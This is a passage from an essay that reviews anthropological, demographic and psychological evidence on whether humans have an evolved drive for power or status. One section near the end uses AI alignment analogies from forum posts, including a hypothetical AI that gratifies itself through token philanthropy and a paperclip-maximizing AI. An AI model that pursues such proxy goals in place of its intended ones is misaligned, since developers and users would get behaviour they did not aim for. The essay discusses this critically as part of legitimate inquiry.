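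Male skew was not significantly lower in societies whose laws or customs imposed monogamy than in others. But in 19 populations with more detailed records, it was higher where a larger share of women had husbands with other wives.

Most of these figures come from people's own reports of how many children they have, and a man may be wrong about which children are his. Usually fewer than 10% of children have a father from outside the marriage, but there are exceptions, such as the Himba, among whom many married women openly have other partners. Anthropologists also collect most of their data in ordinary communities, so the figures rarely include extremely powerful men such as sultans.

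Low skew limits how strongly selection can favour status, because the selection differential is the correlation between status and offspring multiplied by the standard deviation of relative fitness. With a correlation of 0.19 and the standard deviation of 0.7 from the earlier example, the selection differential for men's status would be about 0.13. In a primate species with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.4, it would be 0.70, more than five times as large. Selection has probably favoured status in men less strongly than rank in males of many other primates, because status has less effect on how many children a man has, and men differ less in that number.

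## Why do many forager societies refuse to have rulers?

The Hadza of northern Tanzania have no chiefs. The !Kung San of southern Africa use their word for "chief" as a term of mockery. If our ancestors lived like this for most of our species' history, a desire for power over others would have gained them little and could have got them killed. Higher-status foragers tend to have more children (the average correlation is 0.18), but a man could earn that status by hunting well without boasting about it.

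### How a band deals with a bully

Anthropologists call it "levelling" when group members act together to stop anyone from dominating them. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compares how four African peoples do this, using 666 paragraphs from ethnographies, most of them based on fieldwork between 1950 and 1985.

A San hunter who kills a large animal plays down its size. He may not get to hand out the meat, because among the !Kung that can be the job of whoever lent him the arrow. After a run of successful hunts, a !Kung hunter may stop hunting for a while so that other men get some attention. If someone starts acting superior, people joke and gossip about him, make up songs about his behaviour and criticise him to his face. Older women often start the criticism, which may make him less likely to retaliate. If he ignores all this, he becomes unwelcome and usually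 leaves before the group expels him.

The Hadza rely more on walking away than on collective pressure. Their camps traditionally moved every two to five weeks, and people could freely join another camp, so a man who bossed his campmates around would soon have been left by them. Hadza men also own bows and poisoned arrows. They rarely use them on each other, but the possibility makes people careful. Even small signs of superiority cause offence. According to *Status does not predict stress*, it is rude to insist that campmates ask before borrowing one's things, because this draws attention to who owns what.

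Levelling also depends on how people make a living. The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania traditionally hunted and gathered too, but their lineages own the rights to honey and other products of particular tracts of land. An Okiek who leaves therefore loses more, and Thomson and colleagues found less levelling among the Okiek than among the other three peoples. The Datoga, herders who share territory with the Hadza, have formal leaders and clear differences in wealth, and some men have many more wives than others. The Hadza often trade and intermarry with the Datoga, so they know what it is like to have leaders.

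### Equality that people have to enforce

A lack of wealth isn't enough to explain why many forager societies lack hierarchy. Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that male great apes have dominance hierarchies even though they own nothing.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that people in egalitarian societies deliberately dominate their leaders. In his view, differences in environment can't be the main explanation for egalitarian behaviour, because it occurs in many environments.

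This turns the original objection into evidence for a power drive, because people would hardly put so much effort into mocking, disobeying and deserting would-be rulers if nobody ever tried to rule. According to *Boehm*, a set of notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, Boehm attributes to such people the maxim "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Most members of a band have little chance of dominating the others, so they do better by making sure that nobody dominates.

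Boehm's argument supports the claim that some people try to dominate others, but not that everyone wants to. A band of thirty adults has good reason to be watchful if it contains even one bully. The other 29 may have no wish to command anyone and may simply dislike taking orders, which is a different motive. The bully himself may want power only as a means of getting meat or a second wife.

Foragers who stop moving around provide more telling evidence. When the Lanoh of Malaysia resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased, and elders asserted more influence over younger people. Some !Kung who settled down also acquired central leaders and differences in wealth. These changes happened too fast to be genetic, so people must already have been capable of competing for power. But leadership is also more useful to settled people, who have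 more property to defend and can't escape a quarrel so easily, so even someone who wanted power only as a means would have started competing for it.

### What killing bullies would select for

When ridicule and shunning fail, foragers sometimes kill a bully. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks such executions changed human nature. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) distinguishes reactive from proactive aggression. A man who lashes out when someone insults him shows reactive aggression, while the men who plan to ambush him the next morning show proactive aggression. The two seem to depend on partly separate pathways in the brain, so selection could reduce one without reducing the other.

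An alpha chimpanzee reacts violently when other males challenge him. Wrangham proposes that our ancestors had similar alphas until, more than 300,000 years ago, language became good enough for weaker men to plan an alpha's death. They could attack when he couldn't fight back, so they risked little. Chimpanzees sometimes kill in groups too, but they can't agree in advance on a victim, a time and a place. In Wrangham's account, later generations became calmer because hot-tempered men kept being killed.

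Some of the evidence comes from domesticated animals. Breeders who selected foxes and mink only for tameness also changed other features. Domesticated animals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes than their wild relatives. Human fossils show similar changes, starting with the short faces and small teeth of people who lived at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 315,000 years ago. People also fight within their own groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do.

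Executions needn't have been common to have this effect. Suppose one man in a hundred was executed before having children, and these men were on average two standard deviations more hot-tempered than others. With a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation gives a fall in hot temper of about 0.003 standard deviations per generation (0.3 × 0.02, halved because only men were executed). Over a thousand generations, that adds up to three standard deviations. But if the bullies had already fathered as many children as other men did in a lifetime, killing them would not have made the next generation calmer.

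Nobody knows how often such executions took place. Wrangham concedes that the record is thin, because capital punishment tends to disappear quickly once outsiders arrive. Systematic questioning among the Ju/'hoansi, a San people, uncovered 22 homicides, but that number doesn't show how many of the dead were bullies. It is speculative when language became good enough for people to conspire, and the changes in the fossils could be separate adaptations unrelated to tameness. Wrangham also uses Neanderthals as a model for our earlier ancestors, but *The Goodness Paradox*, a review of his book of that name, gives reasons to doubt that they are a good one.

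If Wrangham is right, executions may have weakened the drive for power or only changed how people pursued it. His hypothesis is about temper, and a calm man can still be very ambitious. The executioners also gained power. Wrangham (2021), *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, describes them as an alliance that could kill anyone in the group and made rules that favoured men over women and demanded obedience from young men. Under such an alliance, a man who wanted power would do best if he could wait for it, share it and stay on good terms with the others. Selection would then have redirected the drive towards alliances and prestige. Modern rulers fit this pattern, since they depend on supporters and seldom have to fight their rivals themselves.

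Executions would have weakened the drive for power itself if they had also killed men who were bossy but calm. They probably did kill some, because foragers punish arrogance as well as violence. But the drive probably wouldn't have disappeared completely as long as prestige brought benefits. Hadza men and women prefer good hunters as campmates, and women prefer them as husbands.

A wish for sole command is harder to explain. Wrangham's 300,000 years amount to about 12,000 generations. The calculation above suggests that even a small, steady reproductive disadvantage should have removed such a wish long ago, yet some men in egalitarian bands still try to take charge. Perhaps such men in the past succeeded often enough to make up for the risk, or perhaps not all of our ancestors lived in egalitarian bands.

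### Did our ancestors all live in egalitarian bands?

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, dispute the usual picture of people in that period (about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago) as living in small, mobile and equal bands. That picture comes largely from recent foragers such as the Hadza and the !Kung, who may be a poor guide. Farmers and states had long since taken over many of the richest river valleys and coasts, and outsiders had also changed the foragers' politics. A 1928 account of the !Kung describes leaders with considerable influence, whose positions seem to have been hereditary. Their influence apparently declined after herders from neighbouring peoples took control of !Kung land.

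Where wild food is plentiful and reliable, foragers often settle down, and some come to have rulers. The Calusa of southern Florida lived mainly on food from the sea. When the Spanish described them in the sixteenth century, a hereditary ruler collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions, and report marked inequality in half of them. People in southern Africa were collecting shellfish about 160,000 years ago, so some of them may have lived in similar societies.

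Such places could have mattered even if they were rare, because each could hold so many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 patches of land of equal size. In 499 of them, people live as sparsely as the !Kung, at 10 to 16 per 100 square kilometres. In the last, they live as densely as some foragers in New Guinea, at 2,500 per 100 square kilometres. That one patch would hold about a quarter to a third of the population, so selection there would affect a good share of the next generation.

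The direct evidence for early hierarchy is much weaker than the argument from food. Graves with lavish goods, such as those at Sungir in Russia, are among the best signs of inherited rank, especially when they hold children too young to have earned anything. But most of this evidence comes from Europe and the Mediterranean and is less than about 35,000 years old, and archaeologists still dispute what it means. Older African sites show that people ate food that could have supported chiefs, but don't show that they had chiefs. Singh and Glowacki reply that few archaeologists have worked in Africa and that rising seas have covered much of the ancient coastline. Coastal caves that remained above water are probably the best places to look for rich burials or large differences in diet.

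Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, suggest that foragers in the last Ice Age deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality as the seasons changed. A man who tried to give orders all year round would have done badly in such a society. Selection might therefore have favoured people who wanted power only when they had a realistic chance of getting it.

Even if hierarchies were common, they would have done little to select for a drive for power where rank passed from parent to child, as it does among female baboons.

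### Equal politics and unequal lives

Egalitarian societies still have inequalities. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, describe them in seven areas of life, including leadership, gender and reproduction. Among the Hadza, for example, initiated men keep the most nutritious cuts of meat for themselves. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources. People in such a society can care a great deal about status, but they stay roughly equal because each of them can resist the others.

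An experiment with the Hadza supports Boehm's picture of people who don't love equality for its own sake but won't let anyone get above them. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that researchers asked 117 adults, in private, to divide food between themselves and an unnamed campmate. When participants started with more banana chips than the campmate, only 40.9% gave any away. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* that the Hadza object to inequality mainly when they have less. The experiment is only indirect evidence about power, since a person can want more food without wanting to give orders.

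Status also seems to make less difference to Hadza lives than elsewhere. In industrial societies, people of low status tend to be more stressed and less healthy, and among baboons the alpha male has higher levels of stress hormones than the male ranked just below him. Researchers tested for a link between status and stress among the Hadza by asking adults in eight camps to name the best foragers and their own best friends, and by measuring the stress hormone cortisol in hair samples. Among 77 women, neither popularity nor a reputation for digging up tubers predicted cortisol. Fedurek, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, found the same for popularity and hunting reputation among 60 men.

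Levelling and food-sharing could explain these results, because a poor hunter still eats and a good one can't push him around. The results are also slight evidence against an inherited craving for status, since people who crave status and don't get it should be stressed. But a sample of 60 would miss a correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, and short hair reflects stress from only the last month or two. The researchers also measured admiration and friendship, but they couldn't compare powerful Hadza with powerless ones because no Hadza had much power over the others.

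### The sincere rebel

Rebels against tyrants sometimes become tyrants themselves. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation. A man who says he wants to be chief so that he can have more wives will attract few followers, and one who hides that motive may be found out, because people are imperfect liars. A man who honestly believes that the old chief is corrupt and that the tribe needs him is more convincing. Once he has won, he discovers that he enjoys power, and he thinks it only fair to take several wives and favour his children. If such men left more descendants, selection could have produced both the honest idealism and the later pleasure in power. The rebel needn't be secretly planning this, just as the young people in the kibbutz didn't plan to avoid inbreeding.

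Yudkowsky described feeling something like this. A journalist had written an unfair article about him, and while writing his own account, he realised he could make the journalist look bad and nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he had to fight down. This is one man's report of his own feelings, and the pleasure may have come from the prospect of revenge.

He acknowledged that egalitarian bands are a problem for his theory. It requires a chief who can take extra wives and meat, but the other members of a hunter-gatherer band would try to stop him. He still thought that hunter-gatherer life must provide an evolutionary explanation for why people enjoy power over others. That doesn't follow, because the enjoyment could be a by-product or learned.

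Levelling is a problem mainly for the end of Yudkowsky's story. It makes the beginning more plausible, because sincere modesty is most useful where people punish open ambition. A man who wants help getting rid of a bully has to convince others that he won't take the bully's place, which is easier if he believes it. Afterwards he might gain only slightly more influence than the others, but selection can act on a small advantage.

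If Yudkowsky is right, people who gain power should enjoy it more than they expected to and use it more selfishly than they had sincerely intended. Researchers could test this by asking people how they intend to use power and then giving it to some of them at random. The choice should be random because people who fight their way to the top may have been unusually selfish from the start. A positive result would show that power changes people, but not that natural selection is the reason. To test that, anthropologists would need to find out whether foragers who led the opposition to a bully later had more children than those who joined in.

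The experiment with banana chips also suggests a way to test Boehm's claim that levelling holds back a widespread wish to dominate. Researchers could privately offer Hadza adults the chance to make a decision for a campmate, with no food to gain and nobody to ridicule them for accepting. If Boehm is right, many would accept. If hardly anyone did, levelling would look more like a defence against a few bullies.

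## Does the explanation survive where the powerful have few children?

Men of higher status tend to have slightly more children in nonindustrial societies, but in rich countries the most successful people had fewer for much of the twentieth century. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. He reviewed evidence that in modern cities, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children than others. This contradicted sociobiologists' assumption that people use favourable circumstances to leave more copies of their genes. These people don't appear to have sought success in order to reproduce.

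Vining found one exception, among people who had their families between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. In these generations, more successful people tended to have more children. He pointed out that sociobiologists cited these generations most often, although the generations before and after showed the opposite pattern.

### Status, sex and contraception

One reply is that status still leads men to have more sex, but the extra sex no longer produces more children. Pérusse tested this in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), using a representative sample of French-Canadian men. The men's status was not correlated with how many children they had. Pérusse then used how often they had sex to estimate how many children they could have fathered. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that without contraception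 and monogamy, high-status men would have had substantially more children than other men.

A share of 62% is equivalent to a correlation of 0.79, which is higher than the 0.66 between rank and mating success in other male primates, so it probably overestimates how much status matters. The number of potential children is also hypothetical, since men who couldn't rely on contraception might have had sex less often or with fewer women. Still, the result suggests that contraception could hide a reproductive benefit of status.

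### Richer men and childless men

Later researchers questioned whether successful men have fewer children. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, point out that some earlier studies included people still young enough to have more children. They add that many studies measured status by job prestige, which mixes income with education. People who study for longer tend to have fewer children, which can hide a positive effect of income.

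The age at which researchers count men's children matters because successful men often start their families late. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, a study of Norwegian men from 32 birth years, found that men with high cognitive ability scores had children later than low-scoring men but ended up with more. A researcher who counted only young men's children could easily have concluded that high scorers have fewer, as Vining claimed.

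Nettle and Pollet avoided both problems by using a study of people born in Britain during one week in March 1958. By 2004 these people were 46 and had nearly finished having children, almost all of whom were born after Vining's exceptional period. The correlation between income and number of children was 0.10 for men and −0.18 for women.

The men's result came from the many poor men in this cohort who had no children. Among men with the same level of education, those with twice the income had about 44% lower odds of being childless. Women with twice the income had 77% higher odds. High-income fathers did not have significantly more children than low-income fathers, and rich men were no more likely to have married more than once.

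Nettle and Pollet also compared the association between men's wealth and number of children across other societies. It averaged 0.13 in three industrial countries, 0.24 in three historical farming populations in Europe and America, and 0.63 in two Kenyan societies where many men had several wives. So the benefit of wealth was smaller in industrial countries but had not disappeared.

Selection may not now favour ambition, despite the benefit for men. If the same genes made men and women ambitious, and ambition raised both sexes' incomes equally, selection in the British cohort would have worked slightly against those genes, because the average of the men's 0.10 and the women's −0.18 is −0.04. But the women's figure is hard to interpret, because many mothers earn less as a result of having children, so a low income need not mean that a woman lacked ambition.

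Income is also only an indirect measure of social power. Fieder and Huber (2012), in *An Evolutionary Account of Status, Power, and Career in Modern Societies*, looked at authority at work. Among 4,491 American men, those who supervised others or could hire and fire had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. Among 5,326 women, those with such authority did not have more children. The result for men fits the theory, but it could also be that employers prefer to promote fathers or that fathers try harder for promotion.

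Hopcroft's *High income men have high value as long-term mates in the U.S.* (2021) used a larger American sample, 55,281 people from a census survey, and also found more childlessness among men with low incomes. Her later work on married people, summarised in the Institute for Family Studies' *The More Things Change*, found that husbands with higher incomes had more children and wives with higher incomes had fewer. This was also true among people with at least one child, so childlessness explains only part of the pattern in the United States, unlike in the British cohort.

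### Women's fertility is changing

Sweden has some of the most complete records, because researchers can link tax registers to birth records. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, Kolk (2022) added up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Men in the lowest income groups had fewer than 1.5 children on average, while men in the higher groups had well over two. Among women born in 1940, those with low incomes had the most children, but by the 1960 cohort the women with the lowest incomes had the fewest, and those somewhat above the median income had the most.

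These incomes include child allowances and parental leave pay, which go mostly to mothers. Kolk explains in *Income and fertility* that if one counts just earnings from work, higher-earning women have more children only among those born in the 1970s. One also can't tell from income over a whole working life whether people had children because they were well off or became better off after having them.

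*Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by measuring income before the birth, using Italian tax records from Tuscany for 2003 to 2022 that cover about eight million person-years. Both men and women with higher incomes were more likely to have a first child. Among married couples, those with two high earners were the most likely to become parents and those with two low earners the least likely. Italy gives working parents less support than Sweden does and has more traditional gender roles, so generous Nordic policies can't be the only reason richer women are now more likely to become mothers. However, the study covers only first births, and richer couples might still stop at one child.

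The link between education and number of children has changed in a similar way. Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues (2019) compared people born from 1940 onwards in four Nordic countries. More educated women used to have fewer children than less educated women, but this difference disappeared everywhere except Finland. More educated men continued to have more children than less educated men.

The newest Nordic figures show a growing gap in childlessness between the least and most educated. In *Growing divergences* (2025), Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues forecast how many people born up to 1987 or 1988 will never have children. In Finland, they expect 46% of men and 36% of women with only basic schooling to remain childless, up from 34% and 20% among those born in 1970. In Denmark, they expect more than 40% of the least educated men to remain childless, but fewer than 20% of the most educated.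 These people were already at least 35, so the forecasts don't depend much on assumptions about future births.

Vining's description no longer fits men in Britain, the United States or the Nordic countries, and it fits women less and less. But this is only weak support for an inherited power drive. Kolk suggests that children are becoming a luxury. If he is right, rich people have more children largely because they can afford them, and a special desire for power isn't needed to explain the pattern. A few decades of higher fertility among rich men also could not have produced a desire that people already had.

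### An old drive in a new environment

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a disposition that helped animals in the environment where it evolved causes trouble in a new one. For example, moths navigate by distant lights such as the moon, so lamps lead them astray. Among our ancestors, people who wanted rank and sex would usually have had children whether or not they planned to. Now people can satisfy both desires without having children, so the theory predicts that some will seek power and have few children.

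Yong, Lim and Li (2023), in *When social status gets in the way of reproduction in modern settings*, make the stronger claim that modern life overstimulates the desire for status. They attribute this partly to larger gaps between people. In a small band, almost anyone could hope to catch up with the most respected members, whereas chief executives now often earn at least 300 times as much as their workers. We also compare ourselves with more people. Our ancestors could compare themselves with about 150 people at most, many of them relatives, but someone with a phone can look at thousands of successful strangers.

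People judge their status by comparison, so getting richer may not satisfy them. Someone who earns $50,000 where the average is $70,000 has lower status than someone who earns $30,000 where the average is $10,000. Yong and colleagues think people respond by putting their time into careers and possessions and delaying marriage and children. They use this to explain why fertility is especially low in developed East Asian countries, where it is as low as 1.1 children per woman. Their account assumes that our ancestors lived in small, egalitarian bands, an assumption Singh and Glowacki dispute.

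Lim, Li and colleagues (2023) tested part of this account and found that people with a stronger desire for status wanted fewer children and preferred to marry and start a family later. But the study measured preferences, which people may not act on. The researchers also acknowledge, in PsyPost's *Desire for social status may lead individuals to marry later* (2023), that they have not yet separated the effects of status competition from those of related variables. For example, someone might want a small family because she enjoys her work, not because she wants status.

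Wanting status can reduce fertility even if people who have status have more children. In a hypothetical firm, everyone used to have three children, but now employees compete for promotion and put off having a family. Those who get promoted eventually have two children, and the others have one. The winners have more children than the losers, but everyone has fewer than before. Something similar happened in the simulations by Baldauf and colleagues, where competing used up energy that could have gone into offspring.

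This flexibility makes the mismatch account hard to test, because its defenders could use it to explain any relationship between power and number of children. To make it testable, they have to specify in advance which cues trigger the drive. The explanation for moths specifies light, so it predicts that they will fly towards a lamp but not towards an equally warm object that gives off no light. The explanation for the kibbutz specifies a shared early childhood.

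The cues that Yong and colleagues propose could lead to similar predictions. If large gaps in status trigger the drive, people should want to wait longer to have children when those gaps widen, even if their own incomes and the cost of raising a child stay the same. The Nordic countries do not fit this idea well, because their birth rates have fallen sharply since 2010 even though their income gaps are small by international standards. A defender could answer that Nordic people now see more rich strangers online. That might be true, but researchers would have to show that this exposure makes people put off having children. Otherwise, they could explain any fall in births by choosing whichever cue fits.

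### Did evolution succeed with status?

Some AI researchers have drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same mismatch. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, and they want to know whether it will keep pursuing the intended goal in new situations. A system whose goals match the intended ones is "aligned". Many people in the field treat human evolution as a warning, because natural selection favoured people who left more offspring, yet people invented condoms once they understood how sex led to children.

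*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes status as a counterexample. People still want status and will spend decades on careers that would have made no sense to their ancestors. They recognise status in money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success.

After many objections, the author called the post badly written and defended a narrower claim. Some people had argued that evolution could make humans want only things they could see, taste or feel, not something as abstract as leaving more copies of their genes. The author replied that people make long-term plans to gain status, which is also abstract. The author contrasted this with men's sexual preferences, which seem to depend on particular visible features. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive.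 But no short list of sights and sounds could describe everything that brings status, and people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. The author added that this doesn't mean evolution aligned humans with reproduction, or that aligning AI will be easy.

Several replies gave examples of misdirected status seeking. People put enormous effort into levelling up a video-game character, or attach themselves from a distance to a famous singer, and get little practical benefit. One commenter imagined an AI with a similar flaw, which would make itself feel good through easy, token acts of philanthropy, such as giving everyone directions to the nearest toilet. A later reviewer was unconvinced by the game and fandom examples, because people might want status in whatever group they care about, however obscure.

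That answer risks making every human activity count as status seeking. Another commenter gave the example of a man deciding whether to see his friends or finish a project. Under the theory, he is seeking status either way, among his friends or at work. A defender replied that the theory still rules out the many things he could do that would gain him no status. This is a reasonable answer if one decides beforehand what counts as status. One could define it by how other people treat a person, and then test whether people play a game less when nobody else can see their scores. If they play just as much, they probably aren't playing for status.

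A more basic objection is that selection's target was reproduction, not status. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and wanting status spread only if it helped them do so. If a developer tries to build an AI that cures diseases and gets one devoted to making paperclips, the developer can't call the project a success just because the AI pursues that goal well. The author had raised a similar worry in a footnote, that people might be choosing the target to fit the result.

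The post also compares a motive, the drive for status, with a result, the number of children people have. People still want both status and sex in conditions very different from those in which these desires evolved, but the number of children each desire produces has changed. It is therefore misleading to say that the status drive carried over while evolution failed to make people reproduce. The wish for children hasn't disappeared either. As one reply noted, many people plan their lives around having and raising them.

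*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, another forum post, is even more optimistic. It argues that humans have been an enormous evolutionary success because there are so many of us, whatever individual people want. Critics replied that selection doesn't maximise population size. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others, but makes everyone in the species have slightly fewer, will spread even if the species eventually dies out. A large population therefore doesn't show that people want what selection favoured.

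The status debate supports a limited conclusion. If people inherited a desire for status, that desire can survive a huge change in their surroundings and guide complicated plans, even when it no longer brings the benefit that made it spread. But people may also come to satisfy it in new ways. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, suggested that people might one day become addicted to flattering digital friends. If they found this as satisfying as the admiration of real people, they could lose interest in influencing anyone.

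## Do people want power for itself or for what it brings?

Someone content with the admiration of digital friends wants esteem, not power. Other ambitious people mainly want nobody above them. A nurse might apply to run her ward because she likes directing people, because she wants colleagues to look up to her, or because she can't stand taking orders from the current manager. An award might satisfy her wish for esteem, and a job in which she works alone might satisfy her wish to be free of managers, but she would need subordinates to satisfy a wish for power over others.

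Any of these wishes can be final or instrumental. The nurse may want to direct people for its own sake or to get the shifts she wants. Whether a wish is final is a separate question from whether it is inborn. Nobody inherits a desire for banknotes, but a miser who goes hungry to protect his savings has come to want money for itself. Most research on ambition measures only one of these wishes and doesn't test whether it is final, so it is weaker evidence for an inherited power drive than it seems.

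### Is esteem a basic need?

The 2015 review by Anderson and colleagues, which concluded that the desire for status, in the sense of esteem, is fundamental, uses four criteria that psychologists commonly apply to basic motives:

1. Satisfying the motive improves people's health and well-being in the long run, and not only their mood.
2. The motive affects a wide range of behaviour, including what people notice and what upsets them.
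3. People do not have it merely as a result of some other motive.
4. It occurs in both sexes and across cultures, ages and personalities.

In the studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods that the review covers, people whose status was one standard deviation higher reported well-being 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. Business students became happier if they gained status when they moved from their classes to their first jobs, and less happy if they lost it. In an experiment, people who were made to feel high in status by imagining meeting someone much less respected than themselves reported greater well-being than people who imagined meeting someone much more respected. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than meeting their other needs did.

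These findings are good evidence that esteem matters to people nearly everywhere, although the Hadza, whose reputations did not predict their stress hormones, may be an exception. Only the third criterion would distinguish wanting esteem for itself from wanting it for what it brings, and the review tests it against only one rival explanation, the need to belong. Respected people were happier even when researchers adjusted for how accepted and liked they felt. But respected people also get better access to scarce resources and more say in joint decisions. Researchers would have to adjust for those benefits too to show that people want esteem for itself. Anderson and colleagues themselves point out that such rewards would produce a widespread desire for status even if evolution had nothing to do with it.

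People also seem to want more esteem than others have. In an experiment with 226 participants, people were happier when they alone had high status than when they were one among equals. In a survey of 715 people, respondents preferred to rank above others even if everyone, themselves included, had less status in absolute terms. This looks more like a wish for rank than for kind words. But it isn't a wish to command, and people who rank above others may expect to get more from them.

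People may well want esteem for its own sake, but the review deliberately leaves out studies of power and dominance. It notes that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to influence others through fear.

### Power over others, or freedom from them

If people want power only as a means to something else, they should stop wanting it when they get that other thing. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues tested this in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, reported in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016). They distinguished influence over other people from autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. A position of power can give someone either or both. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

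This is the clearest evidence that the desire for power is instrumental. On this account, the nurse who applied to run the ward would lose interest if the hospital let her organise her own work. People who experienced power as influence didn't want it more than others did. This counts against the objection that influence might fail to satisfy people because they always want more of it, as the models of a moving benchmark for happiness would suggest. A better objection is that people may be readier to admit, even to themselves, that they want freedom than that they want to give orders.

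However, power may do little to increase freedom. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. People who lacked autonomy tended to lack influence as well, but people with a lot of influence did not have more autonomy than others. A further study of 266 people supported the resulting model. A new head of department, for example, may find that she now answers to the dean, the budget committee and her colleagues. If she concludes that she needs a higher post to be free, she will keep seeking promotion, and an observer could easily mistake her desire for freedom for a love of power.

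Economists have tried to measure the desire for power by making people pay for it instead of asking them about it. In one laboratory experiment, participants valued the right to make a decision beyond the money it was worth to them. They did so mainly because they disliked others interfering in their affairs, and less because they wanted power, which fits the results of Lammers and colleagues.

In Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman's Power Game experiment, participants could accept less money in exchange for deciding what another participant would receive. A substantial share accepted, although they gained nothing else by it. Kindness, spite and confusion about the rules could not explain their choice. This is the best evidence that some people want power over others for itself, but it doesn't show that they were born with this desire. The sums were also small, so it remains unclear how much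 anyone would sacrifice for power in ordinary life.

### Measuring the wish for power

Psychologists were trying to measure the wish for power decades before economists estimated what people would pay for it. David McClelland and his student David Winter doubted that people could report their own motives accurately, so they asked them to make up stories about pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man. Trained scorers then measured the power motive by counting instances in which characters gave orders, persuaded people, tried to impress them, provoked strong emotions or gave help that nobody asked for. The score therefore combines the wish to control people with the wishes to be famous and to matter to others.

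The measure can still predict who rises. McClelland and a colleague examined stories that 237 managers had written when they joined the American telephone company AT&T. Among those in non-technical jobs, men with a fairly strong power motive, a weaker wish for close relationships and a good deal of self-restraint tended to have reached a higher level after 8 and 16 years. The researchers measured restraint by counting how often the men used the word "not". This is some of the best evidence that wanting power raises a person's rank, which is one of the five things that selection for a power drive requires. But these men had restraint as well as ambition, and a telephone company in the 1950s was very different from a band of foragers. The result also doesn't show whether the managers wanted power for itself, since promotion brought them more money too.

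Later experiments tested whether winning is rewarding in itself. Pairs of people competed on a simple reaction task that contained a hidden repeating pattern, and the researchers decided in advance who would win. Winners with a strong power motive learned the pattern better than other winners, while losers with a strong power motive learned it worse than other losers. People tend to learn what leads to a reward, so winning seems to have been rewarding for people with a strong power motive, although little else depended on it. This supports the idea that they wanted something for its own sake, but it may have been winning rather than ruling, since the loser doesn't have to obey anyone afterwards.

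Questionnaires face a similar problem. Davis and Montag (2026), in *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*, analysed eight questions about being in charge, needing to win games and wanting to outperform peers. In samples of 425 and 338 people, all the answers seemed to reflect a single trait. Men did not score significantly higher than women, which is a little surprising if the trait spread mainly because rank brought men more children. Older people scored somewhat lower. The trait was unrelated to life satisfaction, so wanting to dominate doesn't appear to make people happy, though having other people's respect apparently does.

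Social dominance correlated most strongly with anger, at 0.36 and 0.42. People who scored high on dominance also tended to be slightly more curious and slightly less caring. Davis and Montag conclude that social dominance is not a basic emotion. They think people and other mammals learn to use anger to get and keep what they want, and that this eventually becomes an urge to dominate. On this account, people first want power for what it brings and later come to want it for itself. But the basic emotions they measured, together with age and sex, explained less than a quarter of the variation in dominance. The rest could be measurement error or the effect of other experiences, but it could also come from an inborn drive that their scales don't measure.

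### Juice, hormones and genes

In 2005, researchers at Duke University let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between juice alone and juice with a picture of another monkey. By varying the amounts, they could work out how much juice each picture was worth to the monkeys. The monkeys accepted less juice to see the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones.

Rank therefore affects what monkeys find worth looking at, even when looking brings them nothing tangible. But a low-ranking monkey has good reason to watch a male who might attack him, whether or not he wants high rank himself. So the experiment isn't evidence of a wish for power, either for itself or for what it brings.

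Testosterone trials seem a more promising test, because a drug can change what a person wants without changing what rank would bring him. In a 2018 trial, researchers gave 243 men either testosterone or a placebo. The men who received testosterone more strongly preferred high-status brands to lower-status brands of similar quality. They also liked luxury goods more than the placebo group did when the goods were described as raising their owner's status, but not when they were described as increasing their owner's power. If testosterone strengthens a motive, this trial suggests it is the desire for esteem rather than for power.

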